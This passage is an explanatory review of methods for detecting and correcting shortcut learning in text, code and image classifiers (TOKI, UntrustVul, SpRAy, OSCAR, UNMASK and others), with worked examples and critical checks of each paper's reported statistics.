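Tung and colleagues also used TOKI's results to generate test inputs. If a classifier relies on words that are unrelated to the class, using those words to alter texts should be an efficient way to make it fail. They found this approach more effective than A2T, an existing method of altering texts to mislead a classifier, and it needed fewer changes. This result supports TOKI in a way that the human labels can't, because it depends on the classifier's behaviour. If the explanations had listed words that the classifier ignored, they would have been a poor guide to which changes would alter its predictions. However, a successful change shows only that the altered words influenced the classifier, not whether TOKI was right to call them irrelevant.

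### Running time and live monitoring

Tung and colleagues suggest that TOKI could monitor a classifier in live use. With LIME, it took about 100 seconds per prediction on their own set, so one machine running nonstop could check 864 predictions a day. That would be enough for the new issue reports of most software projects, but a service that classifies 100,000 messages a day would need about 116 machines or would have to check only a sample.

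Running LIME probably takes most of this time. A faster explanation method would make monitoring more practical, but its explanations might differ from LIME's, so the accuracy reported with LIME might not apply.

Learning the keywords takes time as well. If explaining a training text also took 100 seconds, 1,000 texts would take about 28 hours on one machine. Because the keywords come from explanations of the classifier, a developer who retrained it would have to repeat this work or use keywords from the earlier version.

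People may not be much slower than TOKI at judging a single explanation. The researchers who rated the issue reports expected to spend 5 to 10 minutes on each one, reading the text and rating two explanations. That is 2.5 to 5 minutes per explanation, compared with TOKI's 100 seconds. But 3,090 reports would take each rater 258 to 515 hours, whereas a program can run overnight and on many machines at once.

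False alarms also make more work for people. Suppose one machine checks 864 live predictions a day and 2% of them are untrustworthy. With the sensitivity and specificity from the researchers' own set, TOKI would raise about 65 warnings, and about 13 would be right. At 2.5 to 5 minutes each, reading the warnings would take someone roughly three to five hours a day, compared with at least 36 hours for all 864 explanations. Because live inputs have no labels, the reader would also have to work out whether each prediction was correct.

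## Can the same check be built for code and images?

TOWER and TOKI can compare an explanation with a class name because both consist of words. A code classifier's explanation lists lines of code, and an image classifier's is usually a heatmap. The meaning of "vulnerable" doesn't help a program decide whether a particular call to `fopen`, the C function that opens a file, is dangerous, since most such calls are harmless. A bright patch in a chest X-ray has no word embedding to compare with "pneumonia".

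Researchers have therefore replaced the class name with other standards. For code, they use past vulnerabilities and the program's structure. For images, they compare heatmaps across a dataset or between models, or they measure how strongly a network responds to concepts a person has chosen.

### Checking the lines a vulnerability detector highlights

Tung and colleagues built UntrustVul to check classifiers that label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. It looks for highlighted lines that could hardly matter, because they resemble no known vulnerability and have no influence on a line that does. It works in five steps:

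1. Take the lines behind the prediction, with their importance scores.
2. Compare each line by itself with lines from past vulnerabilities. Lines that resemble them count as potentially vulnerable.
3. Draw a graph of the function's dependencies. One line depends on another if the other decides whether it runs or sets a value that it uses.
4. For each line, count the steps to the nearest potentially vulnerable line that it can influence.
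5. Combine the importance scores and distances into a single score.

The past vulnerabilities come from BigVul, a public collection of faults and the code changes that fixed them. Because a fix often includes unrelated edits, the researchers filtered the changes with a language model and four tools that inspect code without running it. This left 2,706 of 8,736 vulnerable functions, with about 26,000 vulnerable lines. The researchers trained three language models for code to distinguish these lines from dissimilar lines in safe functions. The models classify each new line by majority vote.

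The final score is

score = Σ (*s* + *v*) / (1 + *d*)

Here *s* is the importance of a line, *d* is its distance from the nearest potentially vulnerable line, and *v* is the importance of that nearest line. If a line is itself potentially vulnerable, its *d* and *v* are both zero. A line that cannot influence any potentially vulnerable line adds nothing.

The paper's example is the file-opening function that LineVul correctly labelled vulnerable, but mostly because of irrelevant lines. The table is based on the assumption that step 2 picks out only line 7, which contains the fault.

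| Line | What it does | Importance | Steps to line 7 | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the function and its input | 0.13 | No relevant path | 0 |
| 3 | Decides which branch runs | 0.06 | 1 | (0.06 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.07 |
| 4–5 | Write an error message | 0.45 | No path | 0 |
| 7 | Opens the file | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 8 | Passes on the data and the open file | 0.19 | No path | 0 |
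| 9 | Closes the file | 0.04 | No path | 0 |

The total is 0.15, so UntrustVul rejects the prediction. Lines 4 and 5 belong to a different branch from line 7. Line 8 uses the file that line 7 opens, but it doesn't affect line 7. Line 1 supplies the data that line 3 checks, and line 3 decides whether line 7 runs, but line 7 doesn't use that data. (Another passage of the paper treats this link as relevant, which would raise the total by 0.07 to 0.22.) For SVulD, which relied more on the dangerous line, lines 3 and 7 alone would score about 0.55 by the same formula.

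### How good are UntrustVul's verdicts?

Tung and colleagues collected about 115,000 correct "vulnerable" predictions from four detectors. They labelled a prediction untrustworthy if the overlap between the highlighted lines and the vulnerable lines was 0.5 or less. In their abstract, they report an AUC of 70–88% and an F1 score of 82–94%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trustworthy prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen untrustworthy one, so guessing gives 50%. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of untrustworthy predictions caught.

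Between 64% and 93% of predictions were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset, which makes the F1 scores look less impressive. If a share *p* of predictions is untrustworthy, a program that rejects every prediction has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*). The table compares the F1 scores on BigVul with this baseline.

| Detector | Untrustworthy predictions | F1 of UntrustVul | F1 of rejecting everything |
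|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 81% | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SVulD | 93% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| IVDetect | 64% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| ReVeal | 80% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Across the four detectors and four datasets, about 89% of predictions were untrustworthy, so labeling every prediction untrustworthy would score 0.94. That equals the top of the range given in the abstract. The scores in the paper's detailed results are lower, from 0.76 to 0.92.

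UntrustVul's one clear win in the table is also doubtful. On BigVul, it caught 71–85% of the untrustworthy predictions and approved 72–89% of the trustworthy ones. If only 64% of IVDetect's predictions were untrustworthy, at most 93% of UntrustVul's warnings about them could have been right at those rates, but the paper reports at least 96% for every detector. The true share was therefore probably higher, which would also raise the score for rejecting every prediction.

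AUC is a fairer measure here, because a program that rejects every prediction gets only 50%. By that measure, UntrustVul was clearly better than guessing and, on average, much better than the detectors' own confidence. It also beat a method that renames variables or inserts function calls and rejects any prediction that changes. For most detectors, that method caught few of the untrustworthy predictions.

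For functions that fail to check their input properly, UntrustVul rejected 25,881 predictions, and 25,716 of those rejections were right. It approved 7,688 predictions, but only 889 of them were trustworthy. A developer could therefore rely on its warnings, but most of the predictions it approved still pointed to the wrong lines. Still, 12% of approved predictions were trustworthy, compared with 3% of all predictions, so approval could help a developer decide what to read first.

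These low shares are partly due to the labels. A prediction that highlights two harmless lines along with the vulnerable one counts as untrustworthy, even if the vulnerable line has by far the highest importance. The labels also differ from UntrustVul in how they treat lines that influence the vulnerable line without being vulnerable themselves. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that overlap only approximates trustworthiness and suggest that people review the labels. About half of the predictions came from one detector on one dataset, SARD, which consists mostly of artificial examples.

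UntrustVul struggles most with safe lines that look like dangerous ones. One function in the study reads its settings from three places. Only the third is a problem, because there the function looks in the current folder for a file called "config", a name that an unrelated file could easily have. LineVul highlighted almost identical lines that read from the other two places. UntrustVul correctly rejected this prediction, but it approved others because it mistook harmless lines for potentially vulnerable ones.

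The researchers also retrained detectors by inserting the irrelevant lines into the training code where they would never run, so that a model would learn to ignore them. This raised the UniXcoder model's F1 for finding vulnerabilities in SARD from 0.14 to 0.59, though an earlier retraining method had already reached 0.56. The average overlap between the lines its explanations pointed to and the vulnerable lines rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, so the explanations still pointed almost entirely to the wrong lines.

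A verdict takes 1 to 1.5 seconds, against about 100 seconds for TOKI. Nobody has to mark the vulnerable lines in new code, because people did that work indirectly by fixing and documenting earlier faults. A new programming language would need its own record of faults, and a new kind of vulnerability might look harmless. Tung and colleagues say that only 0.1% of vulnerabilities are truly novel, but the figure comes from a security company's page on zero-day vulnerabilities. These are unknown to the developer but may resemble old ones. In live use, someone would also have to deal with safe functions that a detector wrongly flags, which the study left out because they have no vulnerable lines to highlight.

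### Grouping heatmaps to find shortcuts

Images have no equivalent of a program's dependency graph. A person can look at heatmaps one at a time, but many images don't contain the shortcut, so a few sensible heatmaps prove little. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole dataset into groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works:

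1. Make a heatmap for each image.
2. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to each other.
3. Use the similarities to form clusters.
4. Ask a person whether each cluster shows a valid reason or a shortcut.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among its neurons, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.6 received inputs of 2 and 1, the neurons that supplied them get 0.4 and 0.2. For two heatmaps *h*₁ and *h*₂, the similarity can be

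similarity = exp(−|*h*₁ − *h*₂|² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, two heatmaps at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01. SpRAy treats these similarities as links in a network of heatmaps. It builds a matrix from them and uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each heatmap a short list of numbers. Strongly linked heatmaps get similar lists, so an ordinary clustering algorithm can separate the groups.

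Delzer and Bender show the result for a digit classifier trained on images in which half of the zeros were red and everything else was white. The heatmaps for zeros formed two clear clusters, one for images the network identified by colour and one for those it identified by shape. SpRAy found these groups without prior information about the colour, but a person still had to recognise that colour is a bad reason for calling something a zero.

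Later versions can use relevance scores from deeper layers of the network instead of from the pixels. This helps when two features occupy the same part of the image, such as the texture of a tissue sample and a colour tint from the laboratory. A pixel heatmap would highlight the same area for both, but deeper layers are more likely to represent them separately.

The study tested this newer form of SpRAy under difficult conditions. It used five image collections, each with a shortcut that predicted the class most of the time:

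- **Squares:** the brightness of a small square is the right evidence, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut.
- **Smiling:** a watermark is bolder on photographs of smiling people.
- **Hair colour:** most blond people in the photographs are women, so gender is the shortcut.
- **Tissue samples:** two hospitals produce images with different tints, and one of them supplies most of the cancer cases.
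- **Ovarian follicles:** growing follicles tend to be larger, but the valid sign of growth is the number of cell layers.

The first four came in two versions each, making nine datasets in all. Each of the eight versions had 800 training images, with only eight images in each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the shortcuts. On one version of the tissue samples, the classifier got 99.0% of the validation images right, because they had the same shortcut as the training images, but only 55.3% of a balanced test set.

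SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine datasets. It failed on both versions of the hair colour task, probably because a network can recognise gender from many features, such as a beard, makeup or the shape of the chin, and these don't form a single cluster. Some of the successes needed extensive tuning, and the researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have found the same clusters.

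### Comparing the heatmaps of three models

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Neural networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, while doctors generally can't identify the features they use. Nobody could then look at a heatmap and say whether it highlights the disease or the patient's sex. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, avoid this judgement by comparing the classifier with two others. Their method, OSCAR, uses:

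- the audited model, which may rely on the shortcut,
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data balanced by the suspected shortcut, and
- a model trained to recognise the suspected shortcut itself.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks the regions by their average importance to each model. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited model relies on the shortcut, its ranking should resemble the shortcut model's in ways that the reference model does not explain.

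Suppose the task is to recognise blond hair and the suspected shortcut is gender. The ranks below are invented, and 1 marks the most important region.

| Region | Reference model | Audited model | Gender model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forehead | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Jaw | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 4 | 4 | 4 |

OSCAR first uses the reference ranks to predict the other two columns with a linear model. For the jaw, it predicts a rank of 2.7 for the audited model and 2.6 for the gender model, but both models rank the jaw first. The differences between actual and predicted ranks are:

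- **Audited model:** 0.1, 0.7, −1.7 and 0.9, from hair to background.
- **Gender model:** 0.8, −0.4, −1.6 and 1.2.

The correlation between these two lists, called a partial correlation, is 0.80 here, which suggests that the audited model uses some of the same evidence as the gender model. OSCAR also multiplies the paired differences to show which regions are responsible. The jaw contributes 2.72 of the total 3.60, or about three quarters.

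In the experiment with photographs, the audited model's training data contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. Other experiments paired patients' sex with fluid around the lungs or with Alzheimer's disease. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. When the researchers added examples of the rare groups, the models made fewer errors on those groups and the correlations fell, to near zero for chest X-rays and below zero for photographs. This shows that OSCAR does not report a strong shortcut for every model.

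OSCAR also separates information a model contains from information it uses. For the photographs, a simple classifier could recover gender from the audited model's internal features with an AUC of 0.982. The AUC was almost the same for the balanced model, 0.972, although that model was much more accurate on its worst group. A test that only measured traces of gender inside the network would have given nearly the same result for both models.

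The result is a correlation between maps and doesn't prove that the shortcut drives the predictions. The balanced model may use shortcuts too. The images must also line up so that a region covers the same part of the face or body in each. OSCAR tests for significance by shuffling the regions at random, which treats them as independent. But neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance, so the test can make a correlation look more certain than it is.

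To use OSCAR, a person must choose the suspected shortcut and supply its label for every training image. They also need enough balanced data for the reference model, and a developer with that data might use the reference model instead. OSCAR is more useful to an auditor judging a model that someone else trained.

### Datasets with several shortcuts

Because OSCAR combines all the images before comparing the models, it can miss a shortcut whose position varies between images. Suppose hospitals put a marker in the top left of some X-rays and the bottom right of others. The median might not rank either corner highly, even if the classifier relied on the marker in every image.

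*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the comparison separately for each image, using two partial correlations. The first measures what the audited model shares with the shortcut model after accounting for the reference model, and the second measures what it shares with the reference model after accounting for the shortcut model. The image regions that support the first correlation form a shortcut map, and those that support the second form a task map.

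A clustering program then groups images with similar pairs of maps. One version assigns each image to a single group, while another lets an image belong partly to several, which suits an X-ray with two markers. For each group, a reviewer sees a typical map, some example images and the error rate.

The researchers applied the method to five datasets, including photographs of faces and birds, chest X-rays and tissue samples. The groups had different error rates, and a reviewer could use them to find subsets containing a large share of the model's mistakes. Covering or suppressing the regions in the task maps made the classifiers perform substantially worse, which is stronger evidence that those regions mattered than a correlation would be. Weakening the shortcut regions while strengthening the task regions generally reduced the accuracy gaps between groups of people or images.

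A region can appear in a shortcut map without being important. In the example with blond hair, the background contributed 1.08 to the total because both models ranked it lower than the reference ranks predicted. A reviewer who thought the map showed what the classifier used would wrongly suspect the background. The method also needs the same labels as OSCAR, so it can find several forms of a suspected shortcut but not a shortcut that nobody suspected.

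### Testing concepts inside the network

A follicle's size and its cell layers appear in the same part of the image, so a heatmap can't show which of them a classifier used. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, can test for each separately. To test for size, a person collects images of large and small follicles from the same class. A program records the activity of one network layer for each image and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector at right angles to the boundary is the direction in which the network represents size.

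The network's sensitivity to the concept is then

sensitivity = gradient · concept vector

The gradient measures how the network's output changes when the activity in that layer changes. Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and the gradient for "growing" is (0.2, 0.9). If the vector for "more cell layers" is (1, 0) and the vector for "large" is (0, 1), the sensitivities are 0.2 and 0.9. An expert who expected the classifier to rely on cell layers would conclude that it relies mainly on size instead.

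This is the closest equivalent to TOKI's keyword list, because an expert can list in advance which concepts should matter and which should not. The expert also has to provide examples of each concept, and the choice of examples affects the result. In the follicle collection, 80% of growing follicles are large, compared with 17% of the others. If the expert took the large examples mostly from one class and the small examples mostly from the other, the vector would mix size with maturity. The test also does not measure the influence of concepts missing from the list.

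### Correcting the shortcut

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a classifier once someone has found a shortcut. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, such as blond men, and averaged the results so that rare groups counted as much as common ones. The last column below is the mean over their nine datasets, calculated from the results they published for correct shortcut labels.

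| Method | How it changes the classifier | What a person supplies | Mean group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 64.7% |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with larger errors | Group labels | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the concept vector for the shortcut from the network's activity | Shortcut labels | 75.2% |
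| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that vector | Shortcut labels | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images that changed the prediction but not the correct class | A verdict on each altered image | 84.1% |

The three methods that use explanations did better on average than the two that don't, and CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets. CFKD uses an image generator to change a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction. If the generator makes a watermark bolder and the classifier switches to "smiling", an expert will see that the person still isn't smiling. The altered image goes into the training data with its original label, and the classifier learns to ignore the watermark.

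The researchers generated four altered versions of each of 1,000 images, so an expert would have had to give about 4,000 verdicts. They used a second classifier in place of the expert, trained on data without the shortcut. A developer who had such a classifier would not need to correct the first one, so the results show what CFKD might achieve with a reliable expert but not how well it works with a real one. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

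The conditions put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. DFR works best with images kept out of the original training, but here it had to reuse the training data, and on eight of the datasets it had only 32 images to learn from. CFKD sometimes failed too. On one version of the tissue samples, it lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2% and left mean group accuracy unchanged at 75.4%.

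Replacing the correct labels with SpRAy's usually made the other methods less accurate. On one version of the squares, however, RR-ClArC improved from 79.6% to 86.8% with SpRAy's less accurate labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the validation data, which contained only two images from each rare group. A single misclassified image could therefore lower a group's measured accuracy by 50 percentage points, and the researchers had to use those measurements to choose the settings for every method that relied on group labels.

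## Does the prediction change when a suspected shortcut is removed?

CFKD uses altered images to correct a classifier, but similar edits can also test one. If a tester deletes "Posting" from a post about atheism and the classifier switches to "Christianity", the tester knows that the word influenced the prediction without having to read an explanation. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of test for text, using a program that proposes possible shortcuts, edits them out and measures how much the predictions change.

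### Three claims about a shortcut

Someone who says that a classifier "uses a shortcut" may be making any of three claims:

- **Correlation:** in the data, the feature is more common in one class than in the others.
- **Excess errors:** the classifier wrongly predicts that class more often when the feature is present.
- **Reliance:** the classifier's output changes when someone removes the feature and keeps the correct class the same.

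A classifier may not have learned a correlation in its training data. Excess errors can also come from another property that tends to occur with the feature. Suppose posts with "Posting" in the header tend to be short, and the classifier tends to label short posts "atheism". It would make extra errors on posts with "Posting", but deleting the word would not change its predictions.

A changed prediction suggests a shortcut only if the correct class stays the same, because removing good evidence can also change predictions. Deleting "hate" from "I hate this movie" should change a classifier's answer, since the sentence is no longer negative.

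### Edits written by people

Earlier researchers mostly edited the relevant evidence and left any shortcuts in place. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. These edits left the film's genre the same, so a classifier that judged reviews by genre would tend to make the same prediction as before. One neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised versions. Training it on both kinds raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. The revisions affected BERT less.

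Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that the experts who build a dataset write contrast sets for its test examples. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one example, most of which change the correct answer. For example, if a sentence correctly describes a picture of two dogs, changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes it false. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. On ten datasets, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. A model that fails a contrast set has misjudged some cases near the original, but one that passes may still misjudge others, because nobody can write every possible edit.

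Kaushik and colleagues found that workers needed about five minutes to edit each review, and the whole project, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778. Gardner and colleagues thought edits that change the answer would be very hard to automate, because a program would usually need a model that could already do the task. Language models can now do many of these tasks, and UNMASK uses two such models.

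### How UNMASK tests a pattern

The main experiments use a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. For each pair, a classifier decides whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). UNMASK works in six steps:

1. **Propose patterns.** The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels. It suggests surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This gave 625 patterns.
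2. **Clean them up.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description. GPT-4o rewrites faulty code, and the program removes duplicates. This left 172 patterns.
3. **Test for correlation.** The program looks for associations between patterns and classes in 70% of the pairs, then tests the successful patterns again on the other 30%. It keeps the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
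4. **Test for excess errors.** It takes pairs that contain a pattern but do *not* belong to the associated class, and checks whether the classifier predicts that class more often than for pairs without the pattern.
5. **Edit the pairs.** GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern but keep the correct class. The pattern's code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
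6. **Measure the change.** The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated class before and after the edit.

The second sample in step 3 guards against chance findings. With 172 patterns and three classes, there are 516 possible associations, and about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% significance test even if none were real. UNMASK also corrects for the number of tests.

Ravuru and Srivastava introduce the problem with the word "never", which they say is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. In their detailed results, that figure is for hypotheses containing any of 21 negation words, including "never", "no" and "didn't". The counts below are reconstructed from the published percentages for the second sample.

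| Correct class | With a negation word | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 158 | 342 |
| Entailment or neutral | 139 | 861 |

odds ratio = (158 / 342) / (139 / 861) = 2.86

This establishes only the correlation. For excess errors, the program looks at pairs like the 139 in the bottom row. If BERT called 20% of them contradictions, compared with 8% of pairs without a negation word, the pattern would pass. (These two percentages are invented.)

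To test reliance, the program measures

Δp = p(class | edited pair) − p(class | original pair)

Suppose the premise is "The museum opens at nine" and the hypothesis is "The museum does not open until noon". GPT-4o might remove "not" by changing the hypothesis to "The museum opens at noon", which still contradicts the premise. If BERT's probability for contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.87, the change, Δp, is −0.08. UNMASK confirms a pattern if the mean Δp is below −0.03 and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

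For negation words, the mean Δp for one BERT model was −0.079, or −7.9 percentage points, across 421 pairs. The t-statistic of −5.75 implies that Δp had a standard deviation of roughly 28 points, so BERT's probability probably changed very little for most pairs and a great deal for a few. The mean shows that BERT relies on negation words to some extent. To tell whether a particular correct prediction depended on them, a tester would have to look at the Δp for that pair.

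### Which patterns the classifiers relied on

The table shows all ten patterns. Each change is an average over three training runs. The runs were apparently of BERT, because RoBERTa's changes were smaller than 3 points for the patterns confirmed only on BERT.

| Pattern | Class | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean change (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
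| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
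| Word like "always" in one sentence, word like "never" in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

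All ten patterns passed the test for excess errors on both BERT and RoBERTa, so that test didn't rule out any of them. Only the edits separated the patterns the models relied on from the rest.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Its odds ratio of 10.01 appears to rest on about six of the 1,500 pairs in the second sample, five of them contradictions. The edits lowered BERT's probability more than they did for two of the patterns confirmed on BERT, but the test had only 27 usable pairs from GPT-4o. The researchers put its power at 0.34, so it would detect an effect of the observed size about one time in three. They argue that the small effect and the confidence interval still fit a model that doesn't use the pattern. However, relative to the variation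 between pairs, the effect was slightly larger than the one for negation words (0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.28). The same effect would have passed the test with about 70 pairs, so the result is better treated as inconclusive.

The claim that RoBERTa is "immune" to three of the patterns is also too strong for at least two of them. The tests for those two used 75 and 47 pairs and gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.17, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

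### Whether a confirmed pattern is a bad reason

UNMASK also proposed ten patterns for each of two collections of film reviews. The patterns correlated strongly with the class and were mostly lists of opinion words such as "awful" and "excellent". UNMASK had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 on BERT and confirmed none, with average changes of only 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since a sentiment classifier should use opinion words.

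The design of the edits makes this result likely. When GPT-4o removes "awful" from a negative review, it must keep the review negative, so other negative words have to remain or replace it. A good classifier will give the same answer, even if it uses "awful" whenever the word is there. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to ignore these words, although one passage in the paper suggests it had. The result also comes from a single training run.

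The results for toxic comments suggest that UNMASK finds good reasons as well as bad ones. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the program confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Six were lists that included words for religious, racial or other groups, and removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 48.5 points. A classifier that treats a mention of a group as a sign of toxicity is using a shortcut. But the largest effect, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good reasons to call a comment toxic. TOKI would probably accept them as related to the class.

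A comment can be toxic without containing one of these insults, so an edit can remove the insult without changing the comment's class. The insult may still be relevant to toxicity, and UNMASK mostly relies on GPT-4o to judge that, instructing it to propose only patterns that are not essential to the task. Someone still has to read the list and decide which patterns are bad reasons for a prediction.

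### Do the edits change anything else?

A language model asked to change one thing often changes others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with film reviews and a reward model, a program that scores how good a text is. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so the initial vowel appeared to lower the score by 2 points.

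The solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changed the edited review back so that it began with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of 0, as expected for an initial vowel. In a second experiment, the researchers measured how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier. As they made positive reviews in the data longer on average, the estimate from single rewrites drifted away from zero, but the estimate from double rewrites did not. The correction assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and don't interact with the feature under test.

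UNMASK compares the original with a single edit, so it has no such protection. The risk is probably greatest for the three patterns based on shared words, which also have the largest effects. Suppose the premise is "The dog slept on the old sofa" and the hypothesis is "The dog slept on the sofa". To leave at most two shared words, GPT-4o might change the hypothesis to "An animal dozed on some furniture". The premise still implies it, but the connection is harder to recognise. A classifier could become less confident for that reason, even if it hadn't used shared words as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property fixed.

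An edit may also change the correct class. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models as judges of edits meant to change a text's class. Judges that were unrelated to the model that wrote the edits, and had not been specially trained on the dataset, agreed best with people. Even the best judges' estimates of the share of edits that had succeeded differed from people's by about 23 percentage points on average. UNMASK uses unrelated models, from different companies, to write and check the edits.

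Ravuru and Srivastava also had a person check 100 accepted edits, and 94 had kept the correct class. Among the sentence pairs, 45 of 50 had. This 10% failure rate for sentence pairs is large compared with the effects in the table. Suppose BERT ignored negation words, but one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair and BERT correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 70 points. The mean would fall by 7 points, almost as much as the 7.9 measured with UNMASK. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the researchers describe the five failures as borderline, with changes such as "never" to "rarely".

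Both models received the same edits, so RoBERTa's results help check whether the edits were faulty. Removing "no" or "none" in pairs with "there" or "is" in the premise clearly affected BERT's predictions but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa's. If the edits had changed the correct class, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too. The patterns confirmed only on BERT are therefore less likely to result from faulty edits than those confirmed on both models.

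Patterns also overlap. In one example about temples in Nepal, a single edit removed four patterns, and the change in probability counted towards each. Removing patterns together helps when a classifier needs only one of two header words, because deleting either word alone would change nothing, though it can't show how much each pattern contributed. When the researchers removed the CivilComments patterns one at a time, interjections no longer passed on BERT, but the other nine patterns still passed.

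### Does removing the reliance help?

Ravuru and Srivastava tried several ways of retraining the classifiers with the confirmed patterns. Better performance on new data after retraining would be further evidence that the patterns were real shortcuts. The method that worked best for sentence pairs trains a small model that sees only which patterns are present, so the main classifier then gains little by learning the same patterns.

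On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose classifiers that rely on shared words, BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Answering "entailment" every time would give 50%. BERT lost no more than 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI pairs.

A simpler search for individual words associated with each class produced much of the same improvement. With the same correction method, BERT's score on HANS rose to 60.5% using patterns from the word search and to 63.8% using UNMASK's patterns. This difference may be chance, because the word-search result comes from a single training run and UNMASK's results varied by about 4 points between runs.

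For toxic comments, the researchers measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one of which was non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. Applying DFR to groups defined by the patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand, so the automatic patterns were a good substitute for hand labelling. The final check with edits made little difference here. Including the one pattern that had failed this check when removed alone gave 70.7%, and the difference from 71.8% is within the variation between runs.

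The corrected classifiers still used the shortcuts, though less than before. For the four methods that the researchers checked, the effect of removing the patterns shrank by 52–62%. They could measure this because they had kept the edited pairs out of training. Another reason for caution about training on edits is that editors often change only a few of a text's relevant features (*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, 2021).

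### Correlations in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first part of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models in which each prompt comes with a preferred answer and rejected ones. In the safety section, answers that refused a request for personal information were far more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 161). In the section on staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words were more likely to be rejected. In mathematics, the preferred answers more often offered to solve the problem "step by step".

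The researchers say that the program recovers known biases of reward models, but they did not test a reward model. The results are correlations in the collection, and some reflect good judgement, because refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. Reber and colleagues found that such correlations can be misleading. When they compared average scores, an answer's length appeared to strongly influence several reward models, but the effect was much smaller when they used double rewrites.

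### Newer models and patterns that code can't express

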